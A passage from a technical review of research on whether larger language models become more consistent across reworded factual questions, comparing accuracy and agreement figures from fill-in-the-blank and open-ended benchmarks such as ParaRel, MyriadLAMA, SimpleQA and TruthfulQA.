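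Between BERT-large and LLaMA-65B, accuracy rose by 27 points, agreement by 11 and strict accuracy by 14. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that accuracy has risen faster than agreement, but the two models differ in much more than size. BERT was designed to fill blanks, while LLaMA only continues text from left to right. If fill-in-the-blank prompts suit LLaMA less well, its scores may understate how many facts it has stored.

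### Which rose faster, accuracy or agreement?

The table below compares the smaller and larger model in each family. Hagström and colleagues tested two sizes of Atlas, a model that looks up passages from Wikipedia before it answers.

| Family | Parameters | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million to 336 million | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million to 355 million | 4.2 | 4.2 |
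| ALBERT | 12 million to 223 million | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion to 65 billion | 8 | 4 |
| Atlas | 330 million to 880 million | 1 | 3 |

Accuracy rose more than agreement in ALBERT and LLaMA, agreement rose more in two other families, and the two rose equally in RoBERTa. The results are nearly the same when gains are measured as the share of failures removed. The larger ALBERT had 17% fewer wrong answers than the smaller one but only 5% fewer disagreements, and the figures for LLaMA are 24% and 12%. Only RoBERTa's result changes, with agreement improving slightly more than accuracy (9% fewer disagreements and 7% fewer wrong answers).

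LLaMA offers the fairest comparison because accuracy and agreement both start at 67%, which gives them equal room to grow. Accuracy gained twice as much as agreement overall, but from 30 to 65 billion parameters, accuracy did not change and agreement gained a point.

The two families in which accuracy gained more also grew the most in size. ALBERT grew about 19-fold and LLaMA about 9-fold, while the other three roughly tripled. Accuracy may gain more only when size increases greatly, but five families are too few to tell, and they also differ in design and training text. The differences for BERT and Atlas are also small. BERT's is 0.3 points, and the published scores for Atlas are rounded to whole points, so each of its true gains could be almost a point higher or lower.

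Accuracy in these tests depends on one wording per relation, while agreement depends on all the wordings, including some bad ones. A model that improved equally on every wording might therefore still improve more on one measure than the other.

### Clumsy sentences and overlapping answers

Hagström and colleagues checked how much of the disagreement comes from the test itself. Six relations include awkward patterns like "died at Edinburgh", and the table shows agreement on those six for two sizes each of BERT and LLaMA.

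| Pair of wordings | BERT-base | BERT-large | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 65 | 72 | 76 | 77 |
| One awkward | 43 | 48 | 56 | 62 |
| Both awkward | 30 | 32 | 35 | 39 |

LLaMA's gain on these relations comes almost entirely from pairs with at least one awkward sentence. On natural sentences, a ninefold increase in size added one point. The larger LLaMA models therefore seem to have improved more at handling awkward English than at answering well-phrased questions consistently. BERT, by contrast, gained most on natural pairs. Both results are tentative because there are so few relations.

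Other sentences become awkward only when the answer is filled in. For example, "Solar Mass is named after Sun" is ungrammatical because it lacks an article before the answer. Hagström and colleagues found this problem mainly in three relations. In those relations, LLaMA-65B's agreement was 43% on facts whose answers caused the problem and 68% on the rest. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored 45% and 66%, so the larger model's gap was no smaller. This pattern would be consistent with models favoring fluent text over correct facts.

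Bad grammar can lower accuracy too. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, studied a translated version of LAMA whose makers translated the patterns and the names separately. In Russian, this gives the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya a masculine verb. When they used Google Translate on whole sentences instead, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% in Russian and from 58% to 67% in Czech, but did not improve in Croatian. They did not measure whether the model answered reworded questions the same way, but the result suggests that some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge come from faults in the prompts.

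Another problem is that the answer lists for 12 of the 30 relations in ParaRel* include separate answers that overlap in meaning, such as Glasgow and Scotland. The list of religions includes Catholicism, Christian and Christianity. LLaMA-65B's agreement is 67% on these 12 relations and 74% on the other 18. The overlap may not explain the whole gap, because the relations may also differ in difficulty. Nor does it explain why agreement rises with model size, since agreement rose by 4 points between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B on the relations with overlap and by 5 points on the others.

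Some facts are too easy because the name gives away the answer, as with the maker of the Nokia N9. Hagström and colleagues compared facts with and without such clues in nine relations. LLaMA-7B's agreement was 87% with a clue and 72% without one, and LLaMA-65B's was 86% and 76%. The larger LLaMA improved only on facts without a clue, where a model has to know or guess the answer. BERT-large depended much more on clues, with 81% agreement when there was one and 55% when there wasn't.

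### MyriadLAMA and the trouble with comparing scores

ParaRel's patterns are good but few, and many resemble one another. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, built a much larger set called MyriadLAMA. They wrote five patterns for each of 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, which gave 4,100 patterns after human reviewers removed poor ones. They also varied the subjects' names, producing about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions.

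MyriadLAMA's patterns vary more in meaning than ParaRel's. One pattern for place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", but people sometimes die elsewhere. One of the researchers scored 200 patterns from each set without knowing which set they came from. MyriadLAMA's patterns received 3.59 out of 4, slightly below ParaRel's 3.67.

In the MyriadLAMA test, models receive an instruction to fill the blank with one word. They generate their answers with greedy decoding instead of choosing from a list. Zhao and colleagues ran the test with and without four solved examples in the prompt. To compare model sizes, they used only the five handwritten patterns for each relation. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, both without instruction tuning, and Microsoft's Phi-3.

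| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Agreement, no examples | Accuracy, four examples | Agreement, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1 | 19.3 | 67.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.9 | 14.4 | 70.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8 | 26.0 | 77.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.2 | 12.7 | 73.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.7 | 22.9 | 82.1 | 46.4 |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 42.5 | 20.7 | 61.1 | 36.9 |
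| Phi-3 small (7B) | 48.8 | 22.8 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 51.7 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 40.1 |

With examples, accuracy seems to rise more than agreement as models get larger. From the smallest to the largest Llama 2, accuracy rises about 11 points and agreement rises 3. The gains are 9 and 6 for Llama 3, and 12 and 3 for Phi-3. Zhao and colleagues also report 71.0% accuracy for Phi-3 medium elsewhere, which would make Phi-3's accuracy gain 10 points. Without examples, accuracy also rises more than agreement in both Llama families, although Llama 2's agreement drops at 13 billion parameters before it rises. Phi-3 is the exception because Phi-3 medium's agreement is 61.7%. The other models score between 13% and 26%, so this figure may be an error.

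These agreement scores cannot be ordinary pairwise agreement, however. Llama 3 70B is right 82.1% of the time, so by the bound in the previous section, both answers must be right in at least 64% of wording pairs. Its reported agreement is only 46.4%, so in at least 18% of pairs, both answers must be right but count as different. That can happen because MyriadLAMA accepts several answers to some questions, such as guitar and piano for the instrument that John Lennon played. The scoring also marks an answer as right if the correct word appears anywhere in it, but counts two answers as matching only if one contains the other. Questions have only about 1.4 accepted facts on average, though, so it is doubtful that these rules explain the whole shortfall.

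The problem is worst for the most accurate models, because they have the most pairs of right answers to lose. It could therefore hide part of the rise in agreement as models get larger, so the gains in the table are weak evidence that accuracy rises faster than agreement. The comparison between Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B has the same weakness. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than seven times as much text and is 2.4 points more accurate with examples, but its agreement is 2.7 points lower.

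Examples had a clearer effect. Four solved examples that used the same pattern as the question raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 24 points and more than doubled its agreement score. Making the model ten times larger, without examples, added 14 points of accuracy and 7 of agreement. Increasing the model's size also didn't make its accuracy less dependent on the choice of wordings. Without examples, Llama 2's accuracy varied by 20 to 21 points between the best and worst selections of prompts at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With examples, the range was less than 3 points.

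Zhao and colleagues also counted how many facts a model got right with at least one of the available prompts. Llama 3 8B got 88% of the facts right by this measure without examples and 86% with them, although its average accuracy rose from 34% to 73%. The examples hardly changed how many facts the model could produce, but they made it produce them far more reliably. Some of the 88% will be lucky guesses, since each question has hundreds of prompts.

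Agreement scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. BERT-large scores 61% on ParaRel, where it chooses from a list and the sentences are fairly similar, but 17% on the full MyriadLAMA, where it can give any word in its vocabulary and the sentences differ more. Agreement also depends on where the paraphrases come from. BERT-base's agreement was 29% between patterns that GPT-4 had derived from the same handwritten sentence and 11% between patterns from different ones. When only the subject's name changed, for example to an alias, agreement was 57%. LLaMA-7B's 67% on ParaRel* and Llama 2 7B's 19% or 42% on MyriadLAMA therefore do not mean that the newer model is less consistent.

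### Newer models

BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and LLaMA are outdated, and even Llama 3 is far behind current models. Recent fill-in-the-blank studies cover newer models, but mostly small ones, because the method works best when researchers can see the probability a model assigns to every possible answer.

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) introduced the closest successor to ParaRel, a test of 7,731 facts in 60 relations. For each fact, a model has to give the true sentence a higher probability than versions with wrong answers. Larger models scored higher in every family, though the two sizes of BERT were almost level. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) extended the test to five wordings per relation and ran it on newer models. Accuracy rose from 22% for Qwen3.5 0.8B to 51% for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 16% for Gemma 3 270M to 54% for Gemma 3 12B.

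Kissling and colleagues study calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, and do not report pairwise agreement. A model that gives its answers 80% probability on average but gets only 60% right is overconfident by 20 points. For Qwen3.5 9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points with a single wording. It shrank to 3 points when the researchers lowered the confidence of answers that did not recur in the other wordings. Much of the overconfidence thus came from answers that the model gave with high confidence in one wording but did not repeat in another.

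The study also tested whether agreement alone predicts correctness. For example, if four of five wordings give the same answer, the predicted chance that the answer is right is 80%. A Brier score measures the error of such predictions, where 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 0.247 and Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.153. Agreement is a better sign of a right answer in the larger model, though still a rough one. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, as Kissling and colleagues point out.

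A second recent study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), found much larger effects of wording, but on how models choose between their own knowledge and a false claim in the prompt. It tested 31 models by placing a false statement before the question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Changing the form of the question altered how often a model gave the true capital by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was for Qwen3 14B, with an alternative wording that began with "Of course". Without the false statement, the share of right answers rose steadily with size, from 28% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 64% for the 14-billion-parameter one, but the study used only one wording per relation for that measurement.

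## Open-ended questions asked in several wordings

Most people ask a model whole questions instead of giving it a sentence with a blank to fill. A model that replies freely can decline to answer, and how often it does so instead of guessing greatly affects how consistent it looks.

### How the 13-model study wrote and graded its questions

Faghih and colleagues used 1,129 factual questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA in *Same Question, Different Answers*. For contrast, they added 989 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 152 maths problems from MATH-500. They tested 13 models, all well behind current ones: four from OpenAI, two of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Six of the Qwen models are from the Qwen-3 series and range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so they offer the clearest comparison by size.

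GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings. It was told to change the structure of some, such as by reordering clauses or making an active sentence passive, and to write others in a particular tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. It then judged whether each new version could replace the original in any context. A smaller model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, checked that the original and the new version implied each other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome for 97% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs, compared with 92% for GSM8K. Changes of meaning are therefore less of a concern for the factual questions than for the maths problems, which contain more details to get wrong.

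GPT-4.1-mini also helped grade the answers and was one of the models tested. It may process its own phrasing more easily than other models do, which would make it look more consistent.

The choice of paraphrasing model also affects how well rewordings keep a question's meaning and how much they vary. Yu and colleagues had several models reword TruthfulQA questions and used DeepSeek-V3, a large model, to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. It judged that 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's rewordings and 99% of Qwen3-8B's kept the meaning. But Qwen3-8B mostly produced near copies, and only 5% of its rewordings counted as highly varied. DeepSeek-V3's own rewordings kept the meaning 96% of the time, by its own judgement, and 55% were highly varied.

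Rewordings that barely change a question make a model look more consistent. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to eight rewordings of each question in SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B's strict accuracy was 10.8% on its own rewordings and 5.7% on DeepSeek-V3's. Its average accuracy differed much less, at 24.5% and 21.6%.

Automatic paraphrases also miss some of the ways people ask questions. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola give "calories cucumber" as a rewording of "How many calories in a cucumber?". None of the instructions Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini would be likely to produce that wording.

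Four models graded the replies to factual questions. A grade counted only if at least three of the four gave it, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5. This rule is probably why the number of questions with a usable result varies among the tested models, from 343 to 419 on TruthfulQA. Comparisons between the tested models therefore use slightly different sets of questions.

### Qwen-3 from small to large

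The table gives the results for the Qwen-3 series without long reasoning, as percentages. "Declined" is the share of SimpleQA questions, in their original wording, that the model did not attempt.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch rate | TruthfulQA split rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch rate | SimpleQA split rate | SimpleQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
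| 0.6 billion | 20.4 | 21.9 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 90.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 47.2 | 62.4 |
| 4 billion | 35.7 | 19.0 | 47.4 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 43.1 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 47.4 | 15.7 | 31.4 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 35.6 | 49.0 |
| 14 billion | 62.6 | 11.7 | 26.0 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 38.5 | 24.8 |
| 32 billion | 65.2 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 28.0 |

On TruthfulQA, accuracy improves more than consistency as model size increases. From 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 48 points, while the mismatch rate falls by 9 points and the split rate by 13. In relative terms, failures to answer correctly fall by 58%, mismatches by 41% and splits by 34%. Accuracy also improves more than consistency on the log-odds scale.

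The split rate rises before it falls, peaking at 4 billion parameters. From 1.7 to 4 billion, any-wording accuracy rises from 37% to 63%, but strict accuracy rises only from 7% to 17%. The 4-billion-parameter model can produce many more of the right answers, though often in only some of the wordings. From 4 to 32 billion, strict accuracy improves more than any-wording accuracy, gaining 27 points compared with 13. The three imaginary models earlier followed the same sequence, with partial learning first and dependable answers later.

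The last increase in size, from 14 to 32 billion parameters, brings almost no improvement. Average accuracy across the rewordings goes from 60.8% to 61.3%. The mismatch rate rises by 2 points, but that is only about eight questions and could easily be chance.

Some of the published split rates are too low to fit the study's other figures. Qwen-3 32B answered 75.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in at least one wording and 44.1% in all of them, so about 31% should have split, not the published 26%. Faghih and colleagues also list separate split rates for the questions each model got right and wrong in the original wording. Combining those gives 50% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 60% for the 4-billion one and 35% for the largest. These rates are higher than the published ones but show the same trend, so the conclusion about size does not depend on which figures are correct.

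### A more accurate model that splits more often

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, but GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 does better on every measure on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, it is more than twice as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini but less consistent.

| SimpleQA (%) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.7 | 38.3 |
| Incorrect | 79.9 | 50.0 |
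| Not attempted | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Mismatch rate | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Split rate | 18.0 | 29.7 |
| Any-wording accuracy | 22.5 | 49.2 |
| Strict accuracy | 8.4 | 25.0 |

Most of the 12-point difference in split rates comes from partial knowledge. GPT-4.1 gets about 24% of the questions right in some wordings but not all, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rest of the difference probably comes from GPT-4.1 declining to answer more often, since switching between a wrong answer and a non-answer also counts as a split.

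GPT-4.1 is more dependable than GPT-4.1-mini on the facts it can produce. Of the questions that each model answered correctly at least once, GPT-4.1 got 51% right every time and GPT-4.1-mini 37%. When a model answered the original wording correctly, its answers to most of the rewordings contradicted that answer in 11% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 17% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's low split rate comes mostly from questions that it gets wrong.

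When GPT-4.1 is scored by its majority result across the wordings, about 4.3% of all SimpleQA questions change from right in the original wording to wrong, and about 4.4% change from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancel out. Faghih and colleagues argue that the gains are evidence against a common explanation for failures on reworded benchmarks, which is that models have memorised the published questions. Memorisation would explain why a model fails on new wordings, but not why it succeeds on them after failing on the original.

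A model that rarely answers can look stable. Llama-3.1 8B declined 96% of the SimpleQA questions and had a split rate of 4%. Its predecessor, Llama-3 8B, declined 58% and had a split rate of 33%, although it was slightly more accurate. On TruthfulQA, where Llama-3.1 8B declined only 43% of the questions, its split rate was 30%. Qwen-3 0.6B's mismatch rate on SimpleQA is low for the same reason.

Rewording also makes some models decline to answer more often. GPT-3.5 declined 54% of SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 65% of the rewordings, and Qwen-3 14B's rate rose from 25% to 35%. GPT-4.1's rate barely changed, from 12% to 14%.

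Whether to count a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" as inconsistency depends on the purpose. For someone relying on the answer, "I don't know" is much better than a wrong answer. But counting such switches can reverse the trend with model size. On SimpleQA, as Qwen-3 grows from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, its split rate falls from 47% to 35%, but the gap between its any-wording and strict accuracy grows from about 2 points to 7. The gap grows because the larger model can answer more of the questions correctly, but most of them only in some wordings. The larger model is therefore more consistent in whether it answers, but the correctness of its answers varies more with the wording.

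### Disagreements that the grades hide

Counting all wrong answers as the same hides some disagreement between them. Faghih and colleagues measured how much it hides on the maths problems, where different numbers are easy to tell apart, but not on the factual sets.

Weak models give different wrong answers to two wordings of a question much more often than strong models do. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 0.6B's answers to two random wordings receive different grades 23% of the time and are different numbers 42% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures are 9% and 11%, because it makes few mistakes. Grading answers only as right or wrong counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it overstates the consistency of small models and understates how much consistency improves with size.

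Whether accuracy rises faster than agreement also depends on how agreement is graded. Between these two models, accuracy on GSM8K rises by 31.5 points, from 62.7% to 94.2%. Agreement on right and wrong rises by only 14 points, but agreement on the number itself rises by 31, about as much as accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rises by 34 points and agreement on the answer itself by 23, so accuracy rises faster by either measure.

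Under the variance formula given earlier, wording accounts for a little under half of the variance in right and wrong answers on GSM8K at every size in the Qwen-3 series. The larger models answer more consistently, but only by about as much as their higher accuracy implies.

The split rate probably misses far more disagreement on SimpleQA than on the maths sets, because most models get nearly everything wrong on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 80% of the questions, and its 18% split rate doesn't measure whether it repeated the same wrong answer. If its wrong answers often changed, counting those changes would shrink or even reverse the gap between it and GPT-4.1.

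### Long reasoning

Qwen-3 models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table compares the two modes, again in percentages.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA mismatch, without → with | SimpleQA mismatch, without → with | SimpleQA declined, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.9 → 20.0 | 9.1 → 28.4 | 90 → 38 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.1 → 17.7 | 21.8 → 13.7 | 62 → 21 |
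| 4 billion | 19.0 → 10.9 | 20.3 → 18.8 | 49 → 27 |
| 8 billion | 15.7 → 8.0 | 16.3 → 20.2 | 49 → 58 |
| 14 billion | 11.7 → 9.9 | 16.3 → 19.2 | 25 → 60 |
| 32 billion | 13.7 → 9.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 | 28 → 46 |

Reasoning lowers the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at every model size. It also raises accuracy, from 65% to 82% for the largest model. At four of the six sizes, reasoning removes a larger share of the incorrect answers than of the mismatches (48% versus 30% for the largest model). At 8 billion parameters it removes about half of each, and at 0.6 billion neither changes much.

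On SimpleQA, reasoning raises the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes. It hardly improves accuracy, presumably because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts and reasoning cannot supply facts the model never learned. But it does change how often the model attempts an answer. A model that almost always or almost never declines has little room to switch between guessing and declining, and the mismatch rate mostly follows this pattern. With reasoning, it rises for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which go from declining about a quarter of the questions to about half, and falls for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which moves the other way. The 8-billion-parameter model does not fit this pattern.

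In the TruthfulQA comparison, the runs with reasoning have usable grades for only 226 to 293 questions, compared with 343 to 388 without reasoning. If the missing questions were the ones with unclear answers, some of the improvement comes from dropping them.

Results for DeepSeek's models are similarly mixed. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and builds on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Yu and colleagues reworded the questions each model had answered correctly, using a small model trained to cause failures. After one rewording of each question, DeepSeek-V3 failed on 33% of the SimpleQuestions items and DeepSeek-R1 on 24%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 did worse, failing on 44% against 37% for DeepSeek-V3, although the two models were about equally accurate.

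### Comparing what the answers mean

Researchers can compare free-form answers by grading them, or by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how close the embeddings are. They usually call the closeness of the embeddings coherence.

Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025) used this method in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*. Their questions came from PopQA-TP, which Rabinovich and colleagues built in 2023 by paraphrasing the roughly 14,000 questions in PopQA. They tested four models on 5,518 questions, each worded five ways, and also counted how many of the five wordings each model answered correctly.

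| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coherence | Right in no wording (%) | Right in 1 to 4 (%) | Right in all 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 5.0 | 43.5 | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| Smaug-72B | 13.9 | 54.5 | 78 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.7 | 81.4 | 76 | 13 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16.7 | 53.2 | 73 | 16 | 11 |

Phi-3 mini has the lowest coherence because its wrong answers vary a lot, which a right/wrong count cannot detect. It also has the fewest questions with mixed results, because it is nearly always wrong. Of the questions it got right at least once, it got only 32% right every time, compared with 42% to 48% for the other three models. As with GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model has few questions with mixed results but is the least consistent on the questions it can answer correctly.

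Lauriola and colleagues emphasise Llama 2, which is by far the most coherent model but not the most accurate. They conclude that coherence is not necessarily tied to performance. That may be right, but embeddings also respond to style. A model that always begins its answer with the same phrase will score higher than one that varies its phrasing, even if both name the same person. Llama 2's results look ordinary when the team counts correct answers.

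Campese and Lauriola later extended the test to six languages and 11 newer models of 3.8 to 235 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from SimpleQA and PopQA-TP. In English, coherence had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and 0.49 with model size. Across all six languages, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.42. With only 11 models, correlations as weak as those across all six languages could be due to chance.

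Coherence rose with size in most of the families, but not steadily. In English, OpenAI's GPT-OSS rose from 44.5 at 20 billion parameters to 55.0 at 120 billion, while its accuracy rose only 4 points. The largest Qwen3 model was 8 points more accurate than the 80-billion-parameter one but slightly less coherent, at 55.0 against 57.2. A similar drop appeared in all six languages, so the English questions alone are unlikely to explain it.

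These gains can't be compared point by point. A coherence of 55 does not mean that 55% of the answers match, because even unrelated answers have some similarity, and two different dates may be very similar.

Some models' scores also varied by language. Qwen3 4B scored 46.7 in Italian and 56.5 in Vietnamese. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese, which has no tenses or plural endings, leaves less room for wordings to differ, but note that other models do not show the same advantage.

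### Agreement as a sign of a right answer

A user might reasonably trust a model's answer more if it stays the same across several wordings of a question. Rabinovich and colleagues built PopQA-TP partly with this in mind. According to Lauriola and colleagues, Rabinovich's team predicted whether a model would answer correctly from how much its answers agreed, how well known the question's subject was, and how certain the model seemed.

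In their 13-model study, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's grades varied across wordings for 23% of the TruthfulQA questions it answered correctly in the original wording, compared with 54% of those it did not. The model was therefore more likely to be right when all its grades on a question agreed, at about 84% compared with 76% overall.

The same was true of nine of the 13 models on TruthfulQA. The other four were the least accurate, and their correct answers were less stable than their other answers.

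On SimpleQA, nearly every model behaved like those four. GPT-3.5's correct answers split across wordings 79% of the time, and its other replies split 46% of the time. When all of GPT-4.1-mini's results on a question agreed, it was right only about 12% of the time, below its overall accuracy of 16%. Among models with more than a dozen correct answers, only GPT-4.1 had correct answers that were more stable than its other replies, and agreement raised its chance of being right only from 38% to about 41%.

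Agreement thus becomes informative once a model is right often enough, which fits what Kissling and colleagues found for larger Qwen models on fill-in-the-blank questions. The SimpleQA figures probably understate how informative agreement is, because they count a question as stable even when a model gives five different wrong answers or declines five times. A user comparing the replies would notice both.

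### Earlier evidence that size brings stability

The best-known study of this question, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024), tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open research project BLOOM. It used 15 natural phrasings for each of five tasks. Two of the tasks depend heavily on knowledge. One consists of science questions, and the other of geography questions, such as which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people. The other three tasks are addition, anagrams and rearranging information.

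The study found that larger models and models with more training after pretraining gave more stable results across phrasings. Its title refers to two problems other than sensitivity to phrasing. The improved models still failed on some questions that people find easy, and they replaced many non-answers with plausible but wrong answers. In the GPT-4 versions, non-answers almost disappeared.

A model that stops declining to answer can no longer switch between declining and guessing across wordings of a question, which would make it look more stable without any gain in knowledge. That cannot explain the whole result, because stability still improved when Zhou and colleagues counted wrong answers and non-answers together.

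The improvement was large between the original GPT-3 and later GPT models and smaller in the LLaMA family. Even for simple tasks such as addition, the models without the later training often succeeded only with carefully chosen phrasings. Some phrasings worked better than others on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so no single phrasing was best. The researchers did not know how often people use each of the 15 phrasings and did not test models that reason at length.

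*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no improvement with model size in a related experiment. Models were asked for each of 3,000 facts twice, once alone in a short question and once as part of a longer question requesting five related facts, so the task changed as well as the wording. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested in a long question to 30% for the fifth.

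Nearly all of the 16 models (1 to 12 billion parameters) were either right in both formats or wrong in both 73% to 78% of the time. Ul Islam and colleagues take this to mean that scale does not improve this kind of consistency.

Overall agreement stayed at about 75%, but the better models were right in both formats more often and wrong in both less often. The reported share of facts right in both formats, minus the share wrong in both, ranges from −0.51 to −0.01. With agreement at about 75%, −0.51 means that a model was right both times on about 12% of facts and wrong both times on 63%, while −0.01 means about 37% and 38%.

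### Newer models under harder tests

GPT-5, released in 2025, gives wrong answers much less often than older models when the rewordings are chosen to cause failures. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of their paraphrasing model, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to produce such rewordings. On TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-32B had originally answered correctly, a single rewording from the smaller version caused a wrong answer 25% of the time, and one from the larger version did so 48% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.5% and 6.2%.

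GPT-5 improved on Qwen2.5-32B more in consistency than in accuracy, measured by the share of failures removed. On TruthfulQA, it failed on 67% fewer of the original questions, and rewording a question it had answered correctly made it fail 82% or 87% less often, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. Consistency also improved more than accuracy on SimpleQuestions and PopQA. But the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than size. The consistency test also covers only questions that a model first answered correctly. Some of those answers are lucky guesses, and a more accurate model has fewer of them to lose.

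Increasing model size alone helped less. Within the Qwen2.5 series, going from 3 to 32 billion parameters lowered the failure rate on TruthfulQA from 32% to 25% with the smaller paraphrasing model, but the rate stayed at 48% with the larger paraphrasing model.

The number of rewordings can change which model looks better. On PopQA, one rewording from the smaller paraphrasing model caused DeepSeek-V3 to fail on 37% of questions and Llama-3.1 8B to fail on 23%. With five rewordings, at least one caused a failure on 48% of questions for DeepSeek-V3 and 63% for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 failed mostly on the same questions each time, while Llama's failures were spread over many.

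In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of much newer models, though mostly not on factual recall. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four closely related variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The variants are similar tasks, not just rewordings of one question, and many rely on images. The researchers kept a family's starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four attempts.

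The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter score, which requires success across repeated attempts and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Part of that drop would occur even if no variant gave the model particular trouble, because a model that succeeds 97% of the time would succeed in all four of four independent attempts only about 89% of the time. But the stricter score also varied widely between models. It ranged from 19% to 92% among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare most closely, although each of them succeeded at least once in 98.5% to 100% of families. On these easy tasks, weaker and stronger models therefore differ almost entirely in how consistently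 they succeed.

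## Tests that reword the prompts of whole benchmarks

A benchmark prompt usually contains an instruction ("Select the correct answer"), a layout with labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and the question itself, sometimes with answer options or solved examples. Researchers can change any of these parts, run all the questions again and measure how much the score changes. They usually report either the spread (the gap between the best and worst scores) or the standard deviation of the scores.

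### How a steady score can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions under two instructions that mean the same thing.

| Questions | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 70% | 70% |

The score stays the same, but four of the ten results change. The difference between two scores only gives the minimum number of changes, because gains and losses cancel out. Up to 60% of the results could change between two scores of 70%, by the bound given earlier.

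Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained small English and Spanish models and reworded the answer options in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The Spanish model went from wrong to right on 126 questions and from right to wrong on 124. About 10% of its results changed, but its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The English model went from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149, and its accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

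Rewording a benchmark's prompts helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the gains and losses cancel out. In four models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example.

The spread also depends on how many prompts the researchers try, since each extra prompt can widen it but never narrow it.

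### Early tests of layout and wording

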